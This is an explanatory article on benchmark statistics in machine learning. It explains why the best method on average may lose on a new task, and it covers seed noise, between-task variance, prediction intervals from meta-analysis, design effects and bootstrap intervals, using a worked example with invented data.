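# Why the method that is best on average over a benchmark may not be best on a new task

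## What a benchmark comparison averages, and what a user with one new task needs to know

A benchmark is a standard set of problems on which researchers compare methods. In machine learning, the methods may be training algorithms, finished models or AI agents, and the problems may be datasets, games or sets of questions. Researchers usually rank the methods by their average score over all the problems. People who consult the ranking often want to know which method will do best on a problem of their own that is not in the benchmark. The method with the highest average may not do best on that problem, even if the researchers ran every experiment correctly.

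Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, asked how to choose an algorithm for a new problem and warned that the usual comparisons could easily mislead. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, listed nine statistical questions in machine learning. The last is which of two algorithms will do better on data from new domains, given results from several old ones. Dietterich called it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning" and left it for future research.

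A *method* is any procedure being compared. A *task* is one problem on which researchers score the methods, such as a dataset or a game, and the *target task* is the new one to which a user will apply the chosen method. Many methods make random choices as they run. For instance, a neural network starts training from random weights, and Dietterich noted that the finished network depends critically on them. A *seed* is a number that fixes these choices, so changing the seed changes the choices. Since one run may be lucky, researchers often run each method on each task several times.

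### From a table of runs to one average

The results form a table with a row for each method and a column for each task. Each cell holds several scores, one per seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) describes this layout, for algorithms that learn by trial and error, as M tasks with N independent runs on each. *1GC-7RC* (2026), for example, tests AI agents on seven research tasks. It first averages an agent's scores over repeated runs of the same task and reports the spread beside the mean. Because the tasks use different scales, it then converts each mean into a percentage improvement over a baseline and averages the seven improvements into one score per agent.

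Researchers average scores across tasks for convenience. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a collection of Atari games as a test for learning agents, observes that readers cannot easily compare algorithms from a large table of numbers. It also shows that an average can mislead. Under one way of scaling the scores, one of the five agents looked dramatically superior on average, but its whole advantage came from a single game, Zaxxon.

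*Generalizability of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2024) classes the seed as a factor that experimenters include only to average out randomness, and the dataset, in a typical comparison, as a factor over which they hope to generalize. Averaging over seeds removes unwanted random variation between runs, but averaging over tasks also removes information about which tasks each method did well on, which a user with one new task may need.

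When only two methods compete, the table shrinks to one number per task, the *paired difference*, which is method A's score minus method B's. If a task is equally hard for both methods, its difficulty cancels out, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out for comparisons in general in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. The difference then shows the advantage of one method over the other on that task.

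Consider an example with invented data. Researchers run methods A and B on ten tasks with five seeds each, which makes 100 runs. They average the five seeds and subtract, which leaves ten mean paired differences, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +6 | +5 | +4 | +3 | +3 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

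The differences add up to 20, so A leads by 2.0 points on average. A also loses on three of the ten tasks.

### Four questions about the same table

Readers turn to such a table with at least four questions in mind:

1. Which method did better on these ten tasks?
2. Which method is better on average over the *task population*, the larger collection of tasks that these ten represent?
3. What will the difference between A and B be on one new task?
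4. Which method should a user choose for that task?

On the ten tasks, A is better by 2.0 points on average. Because the tasks are fixed, the only uncertainty in this result comes from *seed noise*, the variation in a paired difference between runs on the same task. The researchers could make that uncertainty as small as they liked by running more seeds.

The average over the task population is less certain, because the researchers might have picked other tasks. If the benchmark had contained a second task like task 10 in place of task 1, A's lead would have been 1.2 points. Salzberg imagined an extreme case in which two algorithms have the same mean accuracy over a very large population of datasets, but their accuracy on each dataset varies at random. If 100 people compare them separately, about five will find a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Those five would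 be wrong to conclude that the algorithm that did better on their data is better in general. Running the algorithms again on the same benchmark would not expose the mistake, because it draws no new datasets.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for the questions inside a benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on AI evaluation, separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

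The difference on one new task can be far from the average. In the example, the ten differences run from −2 to +6. If the researchers tested a thousand tasks and found the same mix of results, they would know the average very precisely, but the differences would still vary as much, and A would still lose on 300 tasks. The next section therefore calculates two ranges for these data, one for the average and one for the next task.

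Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, ran several versions of a simple classifier on 50 gene-expression datasets. The version that used only 20 selected variables had an error rate 4.5 percentage points lower, on average, than the version that used all of them. This difference was highly significant (p ≈ 0.001), but its standard deviation across datasets was about 10 points, more than twice the average, so the order could well be reversed on a new dataset. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, makes the general point that a significant difference on the benchmark datasets, which is a statistical inference, does not imply that the same algorithm will win on a future dataset, which is a prediction.

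With more than two methods, the one that is best overall can be even less likely to be best on the next task. Painsky reanalysed a comparison of 20 models on 111 datasets. AutoGluon, a tool that trains and combines models automatically, had the best average rank but came first on only 35% of the datasets.

### From a forecast to a choice

The right choice of method depends on what the user wants and what the user knows about the target task. A user who knows nothing that sets the target apart from the ten benchmark tasks can compare the methods by their average *regret*, which is the score lost on a task by using the chosen method instead of the best one for that task. Using A on all ten tasks would lose 1, 1 and 2 points on the three tasks where B is better, for an average regret of 0.4 points per task. Using B on all ten would give an average regret of 2.4 points. The difference is A's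 average lead of 2.0 points, so this user should choose A if they want the highest expected score, although B may still score higher on the target task.

Another user may want the method that is most likely to win, perhaps because only first place in a competition counts. In the example that is again A, which wins on seven of the ten tasks, but a method can have the better average and still lose most tasks. Suppose A had won three tasks by 12, 11 and 11 points and lost the other seven by 2 points each. Its average lead would still be exactly 2.0 points, but B would be more likely to win on a new task. Painsky gives a similar example with ranks. Over five datasets, one algorithm finishes first once and second four times, while another finishes first twice and third three times. The first algorithm has the better average rank, 1.8 against 2.2, even though the second wins more often.

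Knowing something about the new task can also change which method a user should choose. Boulesteix and colleagues discuss two related classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and a simplified "diagonal" version. The full version estimates how all the input variables vary together, which can help when the variables are correlated and the sample is large. With few samples and many variables, those estimates become unreliable. The diagonal version ignores the correlations and should do well when there are none. A user who knows the dataset's size and something about its structure therefore has grounds for choosing that the average over a mixed benchmark does not provide. In the running example, a user whose task closely resembled tasks 8, 9 and 10 would have reason to prefer B.

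*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the step from performance to decision as a separate inference with its own conditions. One condition is that the decision rule should reflect the value of the outcomes to the people concerned. For example, a two-point gain in accuracy may not be worthwhile if the more accurate method costs ten times as much to run, and a table of accuracies isn't enough to determine whether it is.

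### Task populations and exchangeable tasks

Any statement about a new task needs some link between that task and the ones in the benchmark. The usual link is that they all belong to the same population of tasks. Sometimes this population exists, as when a company knows it will have to process all its customers' databases. More often researchers only imagine it, such as "gene-expression datasets" or "programming problems like these".

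Boulesteix and colleagues assume that researchers draw datasets independently and at random from an "area of application". They admit that this is questionable, because researchers may search their favourite database first, and it may hold too many small datasets or too many on one disease. Hand (2006) goes further in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, arguing that a collection of real datasets will not be representative in any formal sense. One can more modestly treat the tasks as products of the process the benchmark's designers used to build them, as Hardy and colleagues do for agent benchmarks. They accept that results then extend to new tasks built the same way, but not necessarily to real-world uses.

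Tasks are *exchangeable* if their order carries no information, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. For a user, the important case is the ten benchmark tasks together with the target. These eleven tasks are exchangeable if, before anyone has seen a result, there is no reason to expect a larger, smaller or stranger difference on the target than on any other task. Independent random draws from one population are always exchangeable, and Painsky, like most people who work on such comparisons, assumes the tasks are drawn that way. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than independent sampling. Eleven datasets from one randomly chosen hospital may all resemble each other and so not be independent, but they are still exchangeable if there is no reason in advance to expect any one of them to differ from the rest.

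Exchangeability means only that the benchmark results are a fair guide to how much such tasks vary. The target may still be a task on which A loses by 2 points, or by more than on any task in the benchmark.

The condition fails easily. A user may have turned to the benchmark because the standard method failed on the target task, which makes that task unusual. Tuning can also make the comparison misleading, even when the benchmark tasks were drawn fairly. Boulesteix and colleagues note that researchers tend to fit a new method too closely to the datasets they develop it on, and that such a method is likely to do much worse on other datasets. If A's developers adjusted it until it did well on these ten tasks, its 2.0-point lead probably overstates how well it will do on an eleventh.

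### When the average is the right quantity

The average matters most to someone who will deploy one method across many tasks of the same kind. Dietterich describes a company that must decide which learning algorithm to build into its e-mail program. The program will learn to filter junk mail from the messages that each user marks. If each mailbox is a task, and mailboxes vary as the ten tasks do, A will be 2.0 points more accurate on average over 1,000 mailboxes. About 300 users would be better off with B, but the company has to ship one algorithm, and A's gains outweigh its losses. The average also matters to researchers who want to know whether a technique is a general improvement.

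Averaging accuracy over a benchmark assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same on every task. Boulesteix and colleagues quote Webb, who questioned in 2000 whether error rates in different domains are comparable at all. Webb still thought that a low average error suggests a tendency toward low error in individual domains, which is a fair account of what the average offers.

A user with only one task can't make up for a method's poor result there with better results on other tasks. Boulesteix and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. A biologist who has collected one dataset asks whether one method will make fewer errors than the other when trained on that dataset, while a researcher asks about the expected difference over datasets drawn from the whole area of application. Either hypothesis can be true while the other is false. Hand likewise argues that someone choosing a method for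 their own problem cares little about its "average performance" across different types of data, and adds that a method with bad results on most types may still excel on a few particular problems.

This matters less in practice when the order of the methods rarely changes from task to task, as seems to be the case in some fields. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence on ImageNet, a large benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs. In one study of 16 models, the ImageNet ranking carried over almost perfectly to other image-classification tasks. When other researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test from new photographs, the models did 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. If A beats B on practically every task, all four questions have the same answer, and a user can find it on the leaderboard.

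## Separating seed noise from differences between tasks

The ten paired differences in the running example vary partly because of seed noise and partly because A suits some tasks better than others. To separate the two, statisticians write the paired difference on task t with seed s as a sum:

difference = d + uₜ + eₜₛ

Here d is the average paired difference over the whole task population. The true difference on a task is the average over an unlimited number of seeds, and uₜ is how far the true difference on task t lies above or below d. The term eₜₛ is the seed noise in one pair of runs. Both uₜ and eₜₛ average zero. The variance of uₜ across tasks is τ² (tau squared), so τ is the between-task spread, and the variance of eₜₛ is σ² (sigma squared). If d is 2 points and uₜ is +3, the true difference on task t is 5 points, and a pair of runs on that task with noise of −1 gives a difference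 of 4.

Subtracting one method's score from the other's on the same task cancels difficulty that affects both equally, but not difficulty that affects them unequally. Suppose A scores 90 and B scores 88 on a large dataset. If A needs more data than B, it might lose 30 points on a very small dataset while B loses only 20, which would put B ahead by 8. This change in the difference between their scores is called method-by-task interaction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that has memorized a particular question and so does better on it than its general ability would predict.

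*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for how much it helps to subtract the two methods' scores task by task. The variance of the difference is the variance of A's scores plus the variance of B's scores, minus twice their covariance. If both sets of scores have the same variance and their correlation is 0.5, testing both methods on the same tasks halves the variance of the difference, compared with testing each on its own set of tasks. The remaining variance comes from seed noise and the interaction between method and task.

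Researchers need at least two seeds per task to separate seed noise from differences between tasks. With a single run, as the Stanford AIMS Lab explains, they can't distinguish a method's special strength on one item from a lucky guess.

### The variance of the average and of a prediction

If researchers run both methods on T tasks with S seeds each and average all the differences, the result is d + ū + ē, where ū is the mean of the T task terms and ē is the mean of the T × S noise terms. Averaging n independent quantities with the same variance divides that variance by n, so ū has variance τ²/T and ē has variance σ²/(TS). The likely error in this average depends on what the reader wants to estimate.

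If only these T tasks matter, the quantity to estimate is d + ū, the true average on them. The observed average differs from it only by ē, which has variance σ²/(TS). Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that measuring seed noise is enough only when the particular questions in a benchmark are the goal, as in a driving test with a public list of questions.

Someone interested in the task population wants to know d. The observed average differs from d by ū + ē, which has variance τ²/T + σ²/(TS).

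A user with a new task wants to know d + v, where v is the new task's departure from the population average. Using the benchmark average to predict d + v gives an error of v − ū − ē. If the new task is drawn independently from the same population, v has variance τ² and the error has variance τ² + τ²/T + σ²/(TS).

| What the reader wants to know | Variance | With unlimited seeds | With unlimited tasks |
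|---|---|---|---|
| True average on these T tasks | σ²/(TS) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the task population | τ²/T + σ²/(TS) | τ²/T | 0 |
| True difference on a new task | τ²(1 + 1/T) + σ²/(TS) | τ²(1 + 1/T) | τ² |

More seeds reduce only the terms that contain σ². More tasks reduce every term except the new task's own τ². That τ² measures how much tasks really differ, so it would remain even if the researchers knew d exactly. A user can reduce it only by learning something about the target task that helps predict v, such as its sample size.

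Extra seeds help more when σ² is large compared with τ². Miller considers a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. When two methods are nearly identical, τ² can be so small that seed noise is the larger source of error. Wang found this for two training runs that started from the same model, where the standard error from variation between questions was only about a sixth of that from variation between repeated answers.

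### Three intervals for the running example

In the running example, suppose σ is 2 points on every task. The ten task means have a standard deviation of 2.71 points, so their variance is 7.33. This is larger than τ² because it includes the seed noise left after averaging five seeds, which has a variance of 4/5 = 0.8. Subtracting this gives an estimate for τ² of 6.53, so τ is about 2.56. The Stanford AIMS Lab applies the same correction when it estimates how much the abilities of AI models vary, since noisy estimates are more spread out than the true values.

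The average difference is 2.0 points. Its standard error as an estimate of the true average on these ten tasks is √(4/50) = 0.28, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about [1.4, 2.6].

Its standard error as an estimate of the average over the task population is √(6.53/10 + 4/50) = 0.86. Ten tasks give only a rough idea of the spread, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26, from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of tasks), rather than the usual 1.96. The interval is about [0.1, 3.9], which narrowly excludes zero, so the researchers could report that A is significantly better than B at the 5% level.

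Now suppose a user runs both methods on one more task, with five seeds each, and averages the results. Seed noise on that task adds σ²/5 to the variance for the true difference, for a total of 6.53 × 1.1 + 0.08 + 0.8 = 8.07. The square root is 2.84, and multiplying it by 2.26 gives the half-width of the 95% prediction interval, which is about [−4.4, 8.4].

The same calculation gives the chance that B will do better on the new task. If the task terms and the noise are normally distributed, zero is 0.70 standard deviations below the expected difference of 2.0. In a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, 25% of the probability lies below that point, so B has about one chance in four of doing better. In the benchmark, B did better on three of the ten tasks.

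With unlimited seeds, and the same estimates of 2.0 for the average and 2.56 for τ, the intervals would be:

| Quantity | Five seeds per task | Unlimited seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average on these ten tasks | [1.4, 2.6] | 2.0 exactly |
| Average over the task population | [0.1, 3.9] | [0.2, 3.8] |
| Difference on the next task | [−4.4, 8.4] | [−4.1, 8.1] |

Even with unlimited seeds, the prediction interval would be only about 6% narrower, and B's chance of winning on the next task would fall only from 25% to 24%.

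More tasks would help the researchers more than the user. With 100 tasks, five seeds each and the same average and spread, the interval for the population average would shrink to [1.5, 2.5], but the prediction interval would still be [−3.4, 7.4]. Even if we knew d and τ exactly, B would still have a 22% chance of truly being better on the next task.

The calculations assume that σ is the same on every task, which may not be true of real benchmarks. Both σ and τ also vary a great deal between fields.

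### Prediction intervals in medicine

Medical statisticians had already faced this problem in *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of several studies of the same question, such as whether a treatment works. Each study corresponds to a task, and the treatment effect, usually the difference between treated and untreated patients, corresponds to the paired difference. Chance variation in which patients joined the study corresponds to seed noise. In a "random-effects" meta-analysis, the true effect also varies from study to study, with variance τ².

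Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, objected to reporting only the average effect and its confidence interval. They compared eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, with 80 artificial studies. The eight trials showed no detectable variation in their true effects, while the effects in the artificial studies varied widely in size and direction. Both sets gave the same average, and their confidence intervals were also the same because the larger number of artificial studies offset their greater spread. A doctor who saw only those numbers could not tell a consistent treatment from one that helps some groups of patients and harms others.

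To show the difference, they proposed a simple prediction interval for the true effect in a new study:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier from the t distribution. If every task has the same number of seeds, SE² is τ²/T + σ²/(TS), so the expression under the square root is the variance derived above for the true difference on a new task. In one of their examples, 14 studies compared people with eating disorders and healthy people on the ability to switch between tasks. The average deficit was clearly above zero (interval 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations), but the prediction interval for a new study included zero (−0.01 to 0.74).

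IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, argued that every random-effects meta-analysis should report the prediction interval beside the confidence interval. They reasoned that a doctor wants to know what a treatment may do for the patients in one clinic, but a confidence interval describes only the average over studies. In their example of seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps, the steroids reduced symptoms by an average of 0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.96. With τ² = 0.148, a standard error of 0.227 and a multiplier of 2.45, the prediction interval ran from a reduction of 1.60 to an increase of 0.58. They estimated a 14.7% chance that the steroids would have no benefit or do harm in a new study.

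The same group then checked published reviews to see how often the two intervals would lead to different conclusions. In 72.4% of the 479 meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect and some estimated variation between studies, the prediction interval included the possibility of no effect. In 20.3%, it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction.

Reviewers had often overlooked the distinction. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) examined 44 reviews that used random-effects models and found that none correctly described the result as an average of differing effects. The paper's reanalyses show that a prediction interval does not always weaken a conclusion. For antidepressants for fibromyalgia pain, the interval ran from −0.83 to −0.02, entirely on the side of less pain. For inpatient rehabilitation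 of elderly patients, it included both benefit and harm, although the average benefit was statistically significant.

The formula has weaknesses, most of which come from having few studies. It assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, which a handful of studies cannot confirm. Higgins and colleagues took the multiplier from a t distribution, setting the degrees of freedom to the number of studies minus two, and called this a compromise. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, see no convincing theoretical basis for it. IntHout and colleagues subtract one instead of two, as does Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. With the ten tasks in the running example, the choice hardly matters. The interval for the true difference on the next task is [−4.1,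 8.1] when subtracting one and [−4.2, 8.2] when subtracting two. With three tasks, the multiplier would be 4.3 when subtracting one and 12.7 when subtracting two.

Cochrane encourages reviewers to use the interval when they have a reasonable number of studies, perhaps five or more, and warns that with fewer it can look far too wide or far too narrow. Mátrai and colleagues add that the 95% is an average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals contained nearly all of the true effects, so the average could be 95% even if a minority contained far fewer. Riley and colleagues therefore went too far when they interpreted the fibromyalgia result to mean that antidepressants will help in at least 95% of settings. Bayesian methods can allow more fully for uncertainty about τ, and distribution-free methods avoid assuming a normal distribution.

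The effects can differ even when the estimate of τ² is zero. The subtraction that produced 6.53 in the running example can give zero or a negative number when seed noise is large, and analysts then usually set the estimate to zero. IntHout and colleagues looked at another 441 significant meta-analyses in which the estimated variation was zero. When they assumed a low level of variation instead, about three quarters of the prediction intervals included the value for no effect.

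Reviews often report I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies. I² is a poor substitute for τ because it depends on how large the studies are, as IntHout and colleagues point out. In the running example, the equivalent percentage is 62% with one seed per task, 89% with five and 99% with fifty, although τ is 2.56 points in every case.

### When tasks resemble one another

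These formulas treat the tasks as independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as several datasets from one hospital or several games with the same rules. If A does unexpectedly well on one task in a group, it will probably do well on the others too, so each additional task from that group provides less new information about the task population.

The running example has 50 paired differences, from five seeds on each of ten tasks. Treating all 50 as independent gives an interval of about [1.1, 2.9]. This is too wide for the average over these ten tasks, and less than half as wide as it should be for the average over the population of tasks. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent.

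Survey statisticians correct for such grouping with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. For groups of m observations, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between two observations in the same group. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the formula to repeated paired runs on the same task, where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between tasks. In the running example that share is 6.53/10.53, or 0.62, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.62 = 3.5. The 50 differences therefore estimate the population average about as precisely as 14 differences would if each came from a different task.

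Now suppose the ten tasks belong to two families of five, and the true differences within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average over all ten tasks is the sum of the ten variances and all the covariances between tasks, divided by 100. Each task shares a family with four others, which gives 40 covariances of 0.5τ² each (counting each pair in both orders). The sum is 10τ² + 20τ² = 30τ², so the average has variance 0.3τ², the same as for about 3.3 independent tasks. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, which gives the same answer, 10/3 ≈ 3.3.

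With the same estimate of τ and the same multiplier, the interval for the population average would widen from [0.1, 3.9] to about [−1.2, 5.2], and A's lead would no longer be statistically significant. Even this interval is probably too narrow. Tasks in the same family vary less than tasks from the whole population, so the observed spread tends to understate τ, and two families provide very little information about how much families differ.

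Adding more tasks from the same two families would hardly help. Forty tasks, with twenty in each family, would count as only 3.8 independent tasks, and no number of tasks from these families would count as more than 4. Ten tasks from ten unrelated families would count as ten.

Real benchmarks can lose even more. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of whether language models can recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment, generates about 45 questions from each rule. A model that answers one of these questions correctly usually answers the others correctly too, with a correlation of about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so the benchmark is equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With each rule treated as a single observation, none of the four closest comparisons between top models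 was statistically significant.

The size of the correction varies widely, so researchers have to estimate it for each benchmark. Miller tested Anthropic's models on DROP and RACE-H, two reading-comprehension benchmarks in which several questions share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H.

Relatedness has a smaller direct effect on predictions. For a new task from a third family, the variance of the true difference is τ²(1 + 1/3.3) + σ²/(TS), so the standard deviation is 2.93 points instead of 2.70. The increase is small because the new task's own τ² was already the largest part of the variance, although an estimate of τ that is too low also makes the predicted spread too small. If the new task belongs to one of the two families, the average within that family is probably a better guide than the average over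 all ten tasks.

All the tasks in a benchmark can also act as one family, because they share an author, a format and a scoring rule. Hardy and colleagues conclude that adding tasks to a leaderboard for AI agents cannot remove the errors caused by the choice of benchmarks or by the software that connects each model to its tools.

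## What repeated runs with different seeds can and cannot show

The running example assumed seed noise of 2 points. In a real experiment, the amount of seed noise depends on which random choices the researchers vary between runs, so two papers that both report "five seeds" may have measured noise from different sources.

### What a new seed changes

A program that trains a neural network sets the initial weights at random, shuffles the training examples and may randomly choose which examples to hold back for testing. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the agent also tries random actions, and the simulated world may respond at random. After training, most language models still draw each word of an answer at random from a probability distribution.

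*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some less obvious sources of variation, including graphics processors (GPUs) that do not carry out a calculation in exactly the same way each time. Fixing the seed does not prevent this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained the same Atari agent twice with each of 100 seeds and found little correlation between runs that shared a seed.

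A new seed normally leaves everything else as it was: the tasks, the code, the scoring rule and the *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. But papers use the word "seed" for several things:

| What the seed controls | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Initial weights, order of examples, random actions | The task and its data |
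| Data split | Which examples serve for training and which for testing | The dataset |
| Sampled answers | The answers a language model gives | The trained model and the questions |
| Scoring | Random choices within the measurement | The trained model |
| Scene generator | The whole test scene | The rules for building scenes |

The scene generator differs from the other things a seed can control, because a new scene is in effect a new task. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses seeds in this way. Robots open the doors and drawers of an IKEA shelf, and each seed specifies which compartments have a door, a drawer or nothing. Eight seeds therefore give eight different shelves, rather than eight runs on the same problem as in most other studies.

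### From five runs to measured variation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed how misleading a few runs can be. They trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). This was one of 126 possible splits, so the experiment shows that such a difference can occur but not how often.

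Still, five runs was a lot at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some reported the average of only their best runs.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured which random choices affect results most. They studied five problems: two with images, two with text and one about which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they made 200 runs in which only that source varied. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples. Researchers who vary only the initial weights therefore miss the largest source of variance.

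Much of the variation from resampling comes from the limited size of the test set. With 1,000 test examples, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points from the choice of examples alone. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this calculation matched the variation they observed quite well.

They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, holding the other random choices fixed. On average, this caused as much variation as changing the initial weights. The total variation on a problem was about as large as the typical gap between successive published records.

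"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends randomizing as many sources of variation as possible, even though this makes individual runs vary more. If every run uses the same data split, every result depends on that split, and averaging cannot remove its effect. Repeating the hyperparameter search for every run would be best but takes a great deal of computation. Searching once and randomizing the other sources came closer to that ideal than randomizing fewer of them, and it took 51 times less computation than repeating the search.

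The list of tasks is also a choice that all the runs share, and a new data split does not change it.

### The stratified bootstrap, step by step

Researchers often lack the computing time for more runs. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so most researchers in the field do between three and ten. Agarwal and colleagues looked for a way to report uncertainty accurately with so few runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary, the median score over the games, took 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. For one pair of algorithms, the published medians had probably ranked the worse one higher.

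They recommended the *stratified bootstrap*. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from data the researchers already have, and "stratified" means that it draws them separately within each task. For the running example, with ten tasks and five seeds, it works like this:

1. From the five paired differences on task 1, draw five at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
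2. Do the same for each of the other nine tasks.
3. Average all 50 drawn values.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The resulting interval is about [1.5, 2.5], close to the [1.4, 2.6] calculated earlier for the average on these ten tasks. Every repetition includes each of the ten tasks exactly once, so task 1 always contributes about +6 and task 10 about −2. The interval therefore shows how much A's lead might change if the researchers ran the same benchmark again, but it gives no information about other tasks.

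The bootstrap interval is a little too narrow because resampling from n runs gives, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With three runs per task, the interval is about 18% too narrow, which would reduce its coverage from 95% to roughly 89%. Agarwal and colleagues checked the coverage by drawing 10,000 small sets from 200 runs of one algorithm. Sets of three runs gave intervals that were too narrow, but sets of ten gave good ones.

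Intervals for a single game were less reliable, and for many games their coverage was below 95% even with 30 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports similarly unreliable intervals on one small simulated problem. With ten runs, four of the intervals it compares missed the average of 250 runs, and the bootstrap needed about 20 runs to be accurate.

Researchers can also resample the tasks. In the running example, they would first draw ten tasks with replacement, then draw runs within each task. The interval grows to about [0.3, 3.7], more than three times as wide. Agarwal and colleagues did this for 55 Atari games in an appendix and also found much more uncertainty. Such an interval describes uncertainty about the average over the task population, not about the result on the next task.

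The same paper proposes a measure called *probability of improvement*, which seems closer to what a user wants. For each task, it estimates the chance that a run of method X will beat a run of method Y, then averages these chances over the tasks. The paper describes the result as how likely X is to do better on a randomly selected task, but that task is selected from the benchmark. The measure's interval also comes from resampling runs within a fixed list of tasks.

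### How quickly more seeds help

Faster simulators now allow researchers to test how many seeds they need. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. The robots had to earn rewards while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval, averaged over tasks and algorithms, was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed the interval by smaller amounts. Part of the early narrowing probably comes from the t distribution, whose multiplier drops from 12.7 with two seeds to 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five.

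The average hides large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width of the interval was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where some runs fail to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The researchers could not have known from those three runs alone that the similarity was due to chance.

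In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) separated scoring noise from training noise. Sparse autoencoders break down a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Because the true features are unknown, researchers compare autoencoders on many metrics. Chanin first scored a single trained autoencoder five times with different seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score on the steadiest metrics, but 23% on one of the noisiest.

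Chanin then trained four variants of one design, using three training seeds for each, and scored ten snapshots of every run on 34 metrics. On nine metrics, each seed led to a different best variant. If the winners were random, this would happen on about 13 of the 34 metrics, so these nine results look much like chance. Differences between the variants clearly exceeded chance on only seven metrics, four of which were basic measures of how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs its input.

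One of the nine metrics was a version of sae-probes, a test whose other versions had some of the lowest scoring noise. Researchers could therefore have scored one trained copy of each variant repeatedly, got nearly the same numbers each time, and still have found a different winner after retraining.

### Repeated answers from language models

For language models, Wang divides the variance into two parts. *Prediction noise* is the variation between a model's answers to the same question. *Data noise* comes from using one set of questions rather than another, where the questions correspond to tasks.

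Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Running the test again will give the same scores, so there is no prediction noise. But for a model that gets half of all such questions right, the number correct varies by about 5 from one set of 100 to another. A lead of 2 is therefore weak evidence that the second model is better.

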